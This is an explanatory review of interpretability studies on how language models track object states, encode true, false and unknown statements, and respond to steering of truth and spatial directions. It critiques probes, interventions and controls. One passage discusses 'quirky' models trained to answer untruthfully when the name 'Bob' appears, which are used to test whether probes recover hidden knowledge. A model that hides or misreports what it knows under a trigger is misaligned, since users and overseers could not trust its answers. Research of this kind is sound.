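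In most of the other models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, rank also fell most for objects removed from the queried box, less for objects removed from another box, and least for the remaining objects. Training on code doesn't seem to be necessary. Of three models without code in their pretraining, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a significant effect of removals from other boxes, and Llama-2-7B did not.

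In CodeLlama-13B, a removal from another box affected the object's rank more when that box was described close to the queried one. This resembles the spread to neighbours found for ordinary lookups, so removal may use positional information too. With two examples in the prompt, the pattern largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B but remained in Gemma-2-9B.

The size of the effect is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. In CodeLlama-13B, the removed object's score changed by about the same amount whether the model answered correctly or not, and the object's rank fell slightly less when the model was correct. Too little suppression therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the model's mistakes in ordinary removals.

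### Three predicted failures

If removal is global, a model should make mistakes whenever an object named in a removal phrase belongs in the answer for some box. Tang and colleagues built three such cases, with 300 texts for each.

In the first, the removal names a box that doesn't contain the object. The pill is in Box 0, the hat is in Box 3, and the text includes "Remove the hat from Box 0". Box 3 should still contain the hat, but a model with global removal will leave it out.

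Another test puts the same kind of object in two boxes. A pill is in Box 0, and a jar and a pill are in Box 3. After "Remove the pill from Box 0", Box 3 still holds both objects, but if removal is global, the model should name only the jar.

In the last case, a removed object is put back. The apple starts in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. The text then reads "Remove the peach in Box 1", followed by "Put the peach in Box 0". The correct answer for Box 0 is the apple and the peach, but the remove tag may still keep the peach out of the model's answer.

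The failure rate in the table is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object named in the removal. For these failures, Tang and colleagues erased the remove tag at the object token and checked whether the model now included the object in its answer. The repair rate is the share of failures in which it did, at whichever single layer worked best. Recall is the share of correct objects that the model named before any repair, and precision is the share of named objects that were correct.

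| Test | Model | Failure rate | Approximate failures in 300 texts | Repair rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box without the object | CodeLlama-13B | 0.84 | 252 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Removal from a box without the object | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 147 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Same object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 168 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Same object in two boxes | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
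| Removed object put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.62 | 186 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Removed object put back | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The highest failure rates come from the test that is hardest to interpret. "Remove the hat from Box 0" is a faulty instruction if the hat is in Box 3. A person might ignore it, or might assume the writer got the box number wrong and take the hat out of Box 3. A model that corrected the instruction in this way would give the same answer as a model with global removal.

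The test with two pills is easier to interpret, because the instruction is valid and names the right box. The failure rates of 0.56 and 0.27 are lower but still substantial. They are good evidence that removing one pill often affects the other, although the models may sometimes omit one of two objects even when nothing is removed. The paper doesn't report how often they do this on the same texts without the removal phrase.

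The missing comparison matters most for the peach in CodeLlama-13B. This model's ordinary errors show that it tends to name either a box's original contents or the objects added later, but seldom both. It could therefore answer "apple" and leave out the peach even if nobody had removed it. Testing the model on a text that puts a new object in Box 0 would show how much of the 0.62 is due to the earlier removal.

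Llama-3.1-70B almost always listed the returned object. If its remove tag lasted for the rest of the text, the model should have failed this test much more often, so a later addition can evidently override the tag. Llama-3.1-70B failed less often than the smaller model in all three tests, but this may not be due to size alone, because the two models also differ in their training.

### What the repairs show

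The repair rates partly make up for the missing comparison. Erasing the sign of removal at the removal phrase brings the second pill back in about 73 per cent of CodeLlama-13B's failures, so the phrase probably caused most of them. If the model had tended to forget second objects, the edit should have helped much less often. The rates of 66 and 59 per cent for the misplaced hat support the same conclusion, although they don't show whether the model had reinterpreted the instruction.

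For the returned peach, CodeLlama-13B's repair rate was only 0.24. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also order the removal and the later addition correctly, which erasing a tag cannot do. The model's general difficulty with added objects could explain the low rate just as well.

The 0.50 repair rate for Llama-3.1-70B in this test means very little, because a failure rate of 0.01 in 300 texts is only about three cases. If the edit was tried on every failure, a rate of exactly one half requires an even number of failures, so the edit probably repaired one of two failures or two of four.

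Reporting only the best layer also inflates the rates somewhat. If many layers work about equally well, one will score highest partly by chance, and choosing it on the same texts used to measure its rate includes that luck in the result. The error should be small with 252 failures, but with two or four failures and 80 layers to choose from, it could account for the whole result. Choosing the layer on half of the failures and measuring the rate on the other half would avoid this.

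A best-layer rate also doesn't show how the effect is distributed across layers. The edit might work across a range of early layers or at only one, and the best layer might differ from test to test. If the edit works at different layers for different texts, the rate at the best single layer would understate how many failures an erasure can repair. Canby and colleagues found in BERT that an edit's reliability varies from layer to layer, so the best layer may be where the method works best rather than where the model uses the tag most.

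These erasures are also not a general fix, and Tang and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept. They applied the edit only to texts in which the model had wrongly left an object out of its answer. In a text with an ordinary removal, the same edit would put the removed object back into the answer, which is how they found the tag. To use the edit as a repair, one would have to know beforehand which removals the model would apply to the wrong box.

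### The unknown path from the tag to the answer

Tang and colleagues traced much more of what the model does with added objects. They found that four groups of attention heads, the separate units within each layer that carry information from one token to another, work in sequence. The first group, at the box number in the "put" phrase, binds the object to the box. The second carries the object's position from there to the box number in the question, the third passes it on to the last token, and the fourth uses it to find the object and raise its score. Information about objects in the opening description follows a similar route, partly through the same heads.

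They found no comparable route for removals. Searches for such routes usually target components that make the right word more likely, but a removal makes a word less likely. The searches also use altered versions of a text, and altering a removal easily produces an impossible instruction, such as taking out an object that isn't there.

One experiment tested whether the remove tag works by position. Suppose a box holds an orange and an apple, in that order, and the text says the apple is removed. Tang and colleagues patched in activations from the removal phrase of another text, where the first object in the box is removed. If the tag means "remove the first object", the model should now leave out the orange and answer "apple". They tried patching the object token, the box number, the full stop and the whole phrase on 200 texts. Patching the whole phrase worked best, but produced the predicted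 answer in only about 15 per cent of cases, with a peak around layer 13. Position seems to play some part, but most of the signal must take another form.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar split between box and object tokens for a different operation, swapping the contents of two boxes. They changed the keys in a selected group of attention heads. A key is a vector at an earlier token that determines how strongly later tokens attend to that token. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting the keys at the box tokens redirected attention toward the other box but hardly changed the answer, moving the difference in score between the two candidate objects by only 0.04. Shifting the keys at the object tokens redirected attention to a similar degree but moved the difference by 4.35, compared with 0.48 for a shift of the same length in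 a random direction.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same split, with a change of −0.02 for the box tokens and 2.70 for the object tokens, although a random direction also produced a change of 1.02. In both models, the box tokens contain a signal that affects the attention heads but has little influence on the answer. Oh and Demberg studied single swaps and left additions and removals to future work, so their circuit doesn't explain how a remove tag at "jar" lowers the jar's score at the end of the text.

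## Statements labelled true, false or neither

The box task always determines where an object is, so its third class never had to represent missing information. But a model may lack the information needed to judge a statement about the world. A language model has probably learned that Riga is in Latvia, but it cannot have learned anything about a city whose name a program has just made up. A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" must still assign one of them to a statement about that city.

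### Two labels and a missing answer

A two-way linear probe labels a statement "true" if its score is above a threshold and "false" otherwise. The two probabilities add up to one, so any evidence against "true" is treated as evidence for "false". A score near the threshold can't be reliably read as "don't know" because, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, it is ambiguous. The model may have no basis for a judgment, or the probe may separate the classes badly in that region. The probe's training data also contain no statements about invented cities, so training does nothing to move their scores toward the threshold.

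Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the three classes by how well a model's learned knowledge supports a statement. A statement is true for the model if its probability reaches a threshold, false if the probability of its negation does, and neither if both fall short. With thresholds of 0.9, a statement with a probability of 0.5 is "neither". This definition alone doesn't require a second direction in the activations, because "neither" could lie halfway between "true" and "false" on a single direction.

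To test this, they used conformal prediction to let two-way probes abstain. The method uses a separate set of labelled statements to find which scores are typical of each class. It then returns every label that fits a new statement's score, and these labels include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time on average. They counted the answer as "neither" if no label fitted or both did. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, a probe based on the difference between the class averages still confidently labelled most statements about invented cities "true" or "false".

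### Statements about things that don't exist

The study uses three datasets of short statements, half of which contain "not". The statements are about which country a city is in (7,252 statements), what a medicine is used for (6,903) and what a word means (8,500). The true and false statements come from reference databases. For the "neither" statements, a program made up names by recombining short letter sequences from real ones, which produced sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then searched databases and the web for each invented place name and discarded any that closely resembled a real one, which left 219 of the 500 invented cities.

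This guarantees that the models had learned nothing about the cities, but it also makes the third class easy to spot, because both names in a "neither" statement are invented while the other statements use real names. A probe could therefore identify the third class by detecting unfamiliar names, even if the model had no internal signal for missing knowledge. Real cities paired with countries the model can't connect them to would be a harder test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented names need further validation as a stand-in for unknown facts.

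Statements labelled "true" or "false" may be ones the model never learned. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labelled "true" because a drug database supports it, but a model with three billion parameters may never have learned this. The correct label for such a model would be "neither" under the study's definition. The researchers removed names that never occur in several large text collections, which reduces the problem but can't show what a particular model learned.

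### Finding the tokens that carry the signal

Most truth probes read only the last token of a statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), is designed to find the relevant tokens itself. It treats a statement as a collection of token activations, only a few of which carry information about its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", for example, no token before "Latvia" can show whether the statement is true.

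The method builds on the support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. To train the detector for "true", it treats every token from the other two classes as a negative example. For a true statement, it assumes only that at least one token is positive. If a statement has ten tokens, and one should score +1 and the other nine −1, the average should be −0.8, so the method requires only that the average reach −0.8. It then scores all tokens in the true statements and labels the highest-scoring ones as positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the statement. Finally, it trains an ordinary support vector machine on these new token labels to get the direction it uses.

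The researchers repeated this for "false" and "neither", combined the three scores with softmax, and used conformal prediction to decide when the probe should abstain. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, including versions trained for chat, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters each.

### Accuracy with and without the invented names

The study measures accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. The table gives averages over the 16 models, using the best layer and no abstentions. The last row shows what a classifier would score if it recognised every invented name and guessed between "true" and "false" for everything else. This score is calculated from the share of each class in the datasets.

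| Training statements | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medicines | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Words | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |
| Invented names recognised, the rest guessed | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Nearly all the scores are well above the last row, so the probes evidently detect something about truth, not only invented words. The clearest exception is the probe trained on cities and tested on words, which scores 0.633, not much higher than the 0.55 available from recognising invented words alone. Scores within a single dataset may be somewhat inflated. The 219 invented cities appear in 876 statements without "not", about four each. The split between training and test data keeps statements with the same pair of names together, but not statements that share only one name, so the same invented city can occur in both.

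A three-way support vector machine trained on the last token did about as well as the new probe when tested on that token, but worse when it used all the tokens in the sentence. The new probe beat it in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the models directly gave lopsided results. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, output "false" far too often.

### Whether "true" and "false" are opposites

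Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. The cosine similarity between the probe's "true" and "false" directions was clearly higher than the roughly −1 expected if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. The two directions spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions, out of a maximum of two.

The training method could produce this result even if the model encoded truth and falsehood symmetrically. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1). The detector for "true" must separate (1, 0) from both other points, and the boundary with the widest margin has the direction (1, −1). By the same reasoning, the detector for "false" has the direction (−1, −1). These directions are at right angles rather than opposite, even though the true and false statements are mirror images, because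 both detectors also point away from the "neither" statements. The new method also trains both detectors against large numbers of irrelevant tokens, which may explain why its directions were less opposed than those of the ordinary support vector machine.

The geometry is stronger evidence that "neither" has its own direction than that truth and falsehood are asymmetrical. But as long as every "neither" statement contains invented names, that direction may partly represent how unfamiliar those names are.

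### Why a good classifier can be a weak lever

The direction that best classifies statements may not be the one that changes a model's answers most in an intervention. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, with the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. They used LLaMA-2 models and simple statements that were all either true or false.

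They first used activation patching to find where information about a statement's truth affects the answer. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found this information at the end of the statement and at the punctuation mark after it. They trained probes at the punctuation mark and later shifted the activations at both places. Each prompt contained two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new statement for the model to label. The new statements gave translations of Spanish words, so most probes had to work on a topic absent from their training data.

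The normalized effect has the same form as the score for activation patching, but uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. With D as the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect of a push from false to true is

(D_pushed − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_false and D_true are averages over false and true statements without a push, and D_pushed is the average over the false statements after it. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. The measure for the opposite push works the same way.

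| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
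| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

When both were trained on cities, the difference of means had several times the effect of logistic regression in the 13B model, although they classified the translation statements about equally well. In the 70B model, their effects were similar.

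Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to features that overlap with truth in the activations. Suppose two true statements have activations (1.9, 0.3) and (0.1, −0.3), and two false ones have (−0.1, 0.3) and (−1.9, −0.3). Truth affects only the first coordinate, but another feature, such as topic, affects both. The mean is (1, 0) for the true statements and (−1, 0) for the false ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0).

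A classifier can do better by using the second coordinate to cancel out the topic. The score x₁ − 3x₂ is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones, and its decision boundary has the widest possible margin. Logistic regression tends toward this boundary when the classes are linearly separable.

Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that, once it was added, its own probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. For the classifier, adding (0.2, −0.6) moves the average false statement from (−1, 0) to (−0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 1. But this moves the first coordinate only a tenth of the way from −1 to 1, whereas adding (2, 0) moves it the whole way. The classifier's push may therefore have little effect if the model's later layers use only that coordinate.

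This depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they also computed x₁ − 3x₂, both pushes would work equally well. The similar results at 70B could mean that the larger model computes something closer to x₁ − 3x₂, but the experiment doesn't test this. The difference of means is safer when nobody knows how the later layers work. Mallen and colleagues cite a proof by Nora Belrose that it has a positive dot product with every linear direction that can tell the two classes apart, so a push along it raises the score of any linear classifier that separates them, whichever one the later layers resemble.

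The probes in the last two rows of the table learned to distinguish likely from unlikely text and were often poor at recognising true statements. Yet pushing along their difference of means had an effect of 0.70 in the 13B model, nearly as much as the 0.77 from the cities statements. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements, so part of the effect may come from making a statement seem more plausible. A test on statements with "not", where likely text is often false, could separate truth from likelihood.

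### Later comparisons of the same directions

Mallen and colleagues found the same contrast in their "quirky" models, which give wrong answers when the name "Bob" appears. When they reflected activations across the plane perpendicular to each probe's direction, the difference-of-means direction changed the models' outputs much more than the logistic regression direction did. But the two probes performed almost equally well after training on easy questions with truthful answers, recovering 69 and 68 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on hard "Bob" questions.

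Reflecting an activation moves it further along directions in which activations vary more. In the example above, reflecting (1.9, 0.3) moves it by 3.8 along the difference of means but by only 0.63 along the classifier's direction. The larger effect may therefore come partly from a larger edit. The interventions also had little effect in the middle layers, where the probes transferred best to "Bob" prompts.

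Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got the opposite ranking in 2025. They stopped a statement before its completion, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activation at the last token toward or away from "true". They measured how much more this changed the log-probability of "Latvia" than that of random tokens of the same length. To compare models, they divided this difference by the remaining variation in the data and took the absolute value of the result. The table includes TTPD, an earlier probe that uses separate directions for truth and for whether a statement contains "not".

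| Direction | Effect of weaker push | Effect of stronger push | Significant effects with stronger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, "true" | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| sAwMIL, "true" | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

These numbers are not comparable with the effects in the LLaMA-2 experiment, even though both papers call their measure NIE. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, an effect of 1 means a complete change from the model's response to false statements to its response to true ones, whereas these numbers only show how large the change is relative to the variation in the data. Because they are absolute values, a direction would score the same whether a push toward "true" made "Latvia" more likely or less likely by the same amount. The significance test also accepts both increases and decreases.

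The two experiments also measured different things. Marks and Tegmark intervened on a complete statement and checked whether the model's judgment of it changed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intervened on an unfinished statement, which they say has no truth value yet, and checked whether the correct ending became more likely. They tried to make the methods' interventions comparable in size by scaling each one to the spread of its probe's scores, but the effects still correlated with that spread. Their result shows that the difference of means doesn't always give the strongest intervention, but it doesn't refute the earlier result.

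A bigger limitation for a three-way probe is that the study pushed only along the "true" directions, so it doesn't show whether the "neither" direction affects a model's answers. One test would be to push a true statement about Riga toward "neither" and check whether the model then answers that it can't tell.

### Moving a premise to change a conclusion

If a model uses truth directions to draw conclusions, changing how true one sentence seems should affect the apparent truth of a later sentence that depends on it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests this with school science questions. One asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the hypothesis gives December or June as the answer. The prompt labels each premise and hypothesis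 "correct" or "incorrect".

An experiment on Llama-2-13B shifted the activations of premises described as correct toward "false" in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. A probe along the same direction then read the hypothesis. The probability of hypotheses that followed from the premises fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of those that contradicted the premises rose. Both changes would be expected if the model uses the premise's apparent truth when it evaluates the hypothesis.

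Logistic regression again had a smaller effect than the difference of means. All the pushes in this experiment had the same length, so the size of the edit can't fully explain the gap. However, Schouten and colleagues measured the result with a probe, not from the model's answer. The experiment shows that an edit to one sentence changes a signal that a probe can detect in a later one, but not that the edit would change the model's answer.

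The probes also responded to irrelevant context. When Schouten and colleagues trained them on hypotheses without premises, adding an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed a probe's output about as much as adding the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error in many cases.

### From stored facts to the contents of a drawer

The argument for a third label also applies to objects, such as a key whose location is unknown. However, the invented names in "neither" statements can reveal their label to a probe, and there is no similar cue for the key. Accuracy on "neither" statements therefore doesn't show that a probe could recognise such a key.

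Truth and location also differ in where the information comes from. The fact that Riga is in Latvia doesn't depend on the prompt, and a model can retrieve it from its weights. Whether the key is in the drawer depends only on the text and can change from one sentence to the next. Since later text can't change earlier activations in a left-to-right model, a truth probe applied at the end of "The key is in the drawer" would still output "true" after Anna has taken the key out. To test the current state, a researcher would have to repeat the statement at the end of the story and apply the probe there.

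Schouten and colleagues provide some evidence that facts found only in the text are harder for such probes. Besides the science questions, they used descriptions of pictures, without the pictures themselves. One example describes children playing in water, which implies that the children are wet. The table gives the average probability that logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, trained with premises present, assigned to hypotheses that follow from their premises.

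| Source of the facts | No premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Calling a premise incorrect largely cancelled its effect for the science questions but not for the pictures. For example, when the prompt rejects the statement that the children are playing in water, the probe still assigns a high probability to the statement that they are wet. The datasets differ in other ways, and the picture hypotheses often contain clues to their own labels. Still, a probe that responds more to the mention of a fact than to its denial would not reliably indicate whether a key is in a drawer. The premise intervention used only the science questions, so it doesn't show whether the same intervention works when the text is the only source of the facts.

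## Steering the spatial relation between two objects

Whether a key is in a drawer or a watch is to the left of a radio depends on the positions of both objects. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to read such relations and then steered a language model toward a different one. They mainly studied above, below, left and right, and added "in front of" and "behind" in some experiments. When steered toward a chosen relation, the model named it in 74.3 per cent of cases. However, because the answer is the name of the relation, the steering may have produced the word without changing where the model places the watch.

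### Sentences and probes

The sentences all have the same form as "The watch is to the left of the radio", with nouns from a list of 61 household objects. The main model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, has 28 layers and 3,072 coordinates per activation. Tehenan and colleagues read the activation at the last token before the full stop, which is "radio" in this example, and trained probes to predict the relation from it. Linear probes were highly accurate in all layers above the third. In layers 8, 16 and 24 their accuracy was 1.00, and nonlinear probes did no better.

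This is an easy test, because the word "left" comes three words before "radio" and attention can copy it there. A probe that only detects which relation word the sentence contains would also score perfectly. "The radio is to the right of the watch" describes the same scene with the opposite word, so a probe for the watch's position should give both sentences the same label. The paper doesn't report this test or any results from a model with random weights.

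Tehenan and colleagues also looked for the positions of individual objects. When they clustered the objects' activations, 77.5 per cent of the examples had the most common relation in their cluster. However, in a left-to-right model, the activation at "watch" in the sentence above is the same whichever relation follows. The clusters for the first object must therefore come from a later token, or from a longer text that mentions the object again, and the paper doesn't specify which.

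### Opposite and combined relations

If the model represents space as a set of axes, "left" and "right" should be opposite directions, and "above" should be at right angles to both. Tehenan and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions. The published values are positive, even though the plots show "left" and "right" on opposite sides. They probably reversed one vector in each pair, so that 1 means exactly opposite. The table uses this interpretation.

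| Pair | Layer 8, all coordinates | Layer 8, after PCA | Layer 24, all coordinates | Layer 24, after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 0.537 | 0.729 | 0.447 | 0.978 |
| Left and right | 0.824 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| In front of and behind | 0.123 | 0.877 | 0.113 | 0.995 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Without PCA, only the vectors for "left" and "right" are close to opposite.

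Part of the improvement follows from the method. The paper describes the PCA step in detail for two smaller models, where it subtracts the average of the four probe vectors, so that they sum to zero, and keeps two directions. Suppose the centered vectors are (1, 0, 0.5) for "above", (−1, 0, 0.5) for "below", (0, 1, −0.5) for "left" and (0, −1, −0.5) for "right". The cosine between "above" and "below" is −0.6. PCA drops the third coordinate, where the vectors vary least, and the cosine becomes −1. This happens only if the members of each pair differ enough along the axes that PCA keeps, so the high values reflect some structure in the probes, but they are weak evidence that the full directions are opposite.

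For combined relations, Tehenan and colleagues added the average activations for "above" and "right" and compared the sum with the average for "diagonally above and right". In layer 24, the mean cosine similarity across the four diagonals was 0.40 before PCA and 0.99 after it. When they included depth, the values ranged from 0.25 to 0.41 before PCA and from 0.82 to 0.998 after it. The agreement may again come from the wording, because a sentence about a diagonal contains both relation words, and activations that only recorded those words would also come close to the sum.

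### Steering toward a named direction

To build a steering vector, Tehenan and colleagues took a direction found with PCA and mapped it back into the full activation space. They multiplied it by a strength α and added it at the final token of the prompt. The model had to name the object's spatial direction, and an answer counted as a success if its wording matched the steered relation.

| Steered relation | Successes in 100 attempts | 95 per cent confidence interval |
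|---|---|---|
| Above | 100 | 96.3 to 100 |
| Below | 100 | 96.3 to 100 |
| Left | 100 | 96.3 to 100 |
| Right | 79 | 70.0 to 85.8 |
| In front of | 62 | 52.2 to 70.9 |
| Behind | 5 | 2.2 to 11.2 |

The rate is 74.3 per cent across all six relations and 94.8 per cent for the four main ones. The paper doesn't report how often the model gave the target answer without a push, or the effect of a random push of the same length. It also doesn't give the strength or the layer used to get these figures.

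The rate without a push matters because some sentences may already have stated the target relation. If the sentences were divided equally among the six relations, a model that ignored the push and answered correctly would match the target about 17 per cent of the time. The rate for "behind" is well below that, so either the sentences never stated the target relation or the push made "behind" less likely.

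Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. This might explain its 62 per cent rate, but "behind" is a single word and has by far the lowest rate. The probes decoded all the relations almost perfectly, so their accuracy does not explain the failure either. In the full activation space, "in front of" and "behind" were far from opposite, and the axis PCA extracted may represent "behind" badly.

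### Moving an object or promoting a word

A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation with an output vector u for that word. If a researcher adds αv after the last layer, the score of "right" relative to "left" changes by

α(u_right − u_left)·v

leaving aside the normalisation that the model applies before this step. Suppose the model prefers "left" by 3 and this quantity is 5. The model then answers "right", whatever its activations contain about the watch.

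A vector added at an earlier layer passes through more of the model's computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes adding a vector at the last layer as essentially a direct token substitution, whereas a vector added slightly earlier can affect further processing. But the residual stream also carries the earlier vector forward to the output, so adding a vector at a middle layer can still directly make a particular word more likely.

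The steering vectors probably encode the words themselves to some extent, since every sentence labelled "right" includes the word "right". Even a direction learned from pictures can overlap with a word. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, estimated vectors for object locations in images and found that the activation for the word "left" lay closer to the vectors for locations on the left.

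The final token is also a poor place to intervene on an object's position. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) used activation patching to trace how models answer questions about left, right, above and below. When two objects swapped places in the description, patches at the description's tokens restored the original answer in early to middle layers. Patches at the objects' names in the question worked in middle layers, and patches at the final token worked only in late layers. In those late layers, the model seems to be forming its answer from positions it has already compared.

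A random push of the same length is a useful control for general damage, but it can't rule out word promotion. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of steering a model from one language to another, uses random directions scaled to the length of the real push. These directions are nearly at right angles to the real one because the space has 2,048 coordinates. They would usually be nearly at right angles to u_right − u_left as well, so they would not promote "right". A better comparison is a push along u_right − u_left, scaled to have the same direct effect on the two words' scores as the real push. If it changes the answers as often as the real push does, the experiment gives no reason to think an object has moved.

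### Questions about a watch, a radio and a lamp

Suppose a text says that the watch and the lamp are both to the left of the radio. A researcher edits the model's activations to move the watch to the radio's right. The table compares the answers expected if this works with those expected if the edit only makes the word "right" more likely.

| Question | Before the edit | Watch moved | Only "right" promoted |
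|---|---|---|---|
| Is the watch to the left or right of the radio? | Left | Right | Right |
| Is the radio to the left or right of the watch? | Right | Left | Right |
| Is the lamp to the left or right of the radio? | Left | Left | Right |
| Going from left to right, which comes first, the watch or the radio? | The watch | The radio | The watch |

Tehenan and colleagues report using only the first kind of question, which can't distinguish the two explanations. They didn't ask the converse question, a question about a third object, or a question whose answer avoids the steered word. They also didn't steer at the object's own token.

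The location of the edit also affects how to interpret the answer to the converse question. A vector added at the end of each question might mean "the first object named is to the right of the second". In the converse question, that would put the radio to the right of the watch, as in the original text, so the answer "right" would be compatible with a real spatial signal. To avoid this, the researcher can edit the activations once, where the text describes the watch, and leave the questions unedited. All four questions would then start from the same edited description.

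A model may also contradict itself without any edit. Song and colleagues gave three text-only models written descriptions of photographs and asked about each pair of objects in both directions. The models answered 63.8, 70.8 and 74.5 per cent of the original questions correctly, but got both directions right in only 38.6, 46.9 and 50.0 per cent of cases. If both directions were equally difficult and the errors were independent, the models would get both right in about 41, 50 and 56 per cent of cases. On simpler artificial scenes, two other models nearly always answered "left" or "above", so they were right half the time but never in both directions. An editing experiment should therefore start from texts on which the model answers all the questions correctly.

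### Pushes at the objects' own tokens

Song and colleagues also steered at the objects' names in the question. They first estimated an average vector for each position, after subtracting what objects of the same colour and shape had in common. To swap the watch and the radio, they would add the "right" vector minus the "left" vector at "watch" and subtract it at "radio". At the best layer, this changed the answer to the one implied by the swap in 47.4 per cent of cases for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 65.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 46.4 per cent for Mistral-Nemo. Random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled position labels and vectors at right angles to the real ones had much weaker effects.

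The two pushes are equal and opposite, so a general preference for the word "right" should largely cancel out. To give the new answer, the model has to distinguish which object received which push. Success here is considerably better evidence that the model represents position than success with a push at the final token, although the success rates are lower. The position signal in the question also depends on the description. When Song and colleagues replaced the activations at the objects' names in the description with those from the swapped version, the signal shifted and 10 to 20 per cent of answers changed, averaged over all layers. They didn't ask the converse question after moving an object in this way.

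Kang and colleagues steered at object names in 11 models that answer questions about images. Steering flipped a median of about 64 per cent of answers, compared with 29.5 per cent for noise of the same length, so the flip rate is hard to interpret without a random baseline. They also used questions whose answers were not "left" or "right". Steering an object away from another made "far" more likely and "near" less likely, and steering it between two others made the model more likely to agree that it was in between. Making the words "left" or "right" more likely can't easily explain either result.

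However, Kang and colleagues made these pushes very large, scaling each location vector to five times the length of the activation. An answer in different words can also change for the wrong reason. In LLaVA-1.5, pushing an object upward made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely, although a higher position doesn't put an object in front of another.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of test to facts about countries and words. It suppresses the internal components for a concept in the prompt, such as China, and strengthens those for another, such as Nigeria. The model should then answer "English" when asked for the country's language, a word that names neither country. Across the study's tasks, such edits succeeded 48 to 96 per cent of the time on average. For the watch, the corresponding question is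 which object comes first from left to right. Neither Tehenan and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report asking a text-only model such a question after steering it.

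## Checking whether an error lies in the probe or the model

Suppose a probe returns "in" after a story in which Anna took the key out. Either the model has failed to update the key's state, or the probe has misread an activation that contains the right answer or no answer. We can't distinguish these cases by accuracy alone. An informal experiment posted online in 2026 tested for this difference using simulated login sessions. It covered only one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with one set of rules and six states, so its results may not generalise, but its control tests apply equally to three-way probes.

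### Six states of a login session

In the simulated system, users can always read but must log in to write. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count. A session is therefore logged in, locked, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. If an action breaks a rule, the session enters a sixth state, "rule broken", and stays there.

Confusing two of these states matters because some later action is legal in one and illegal in the other. For example, another login attempt is allowed after two failures but not once the account is locked. The state never appears in the transcripts, and the third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so the only way to tell that the account is locked is to count the failed attempts.

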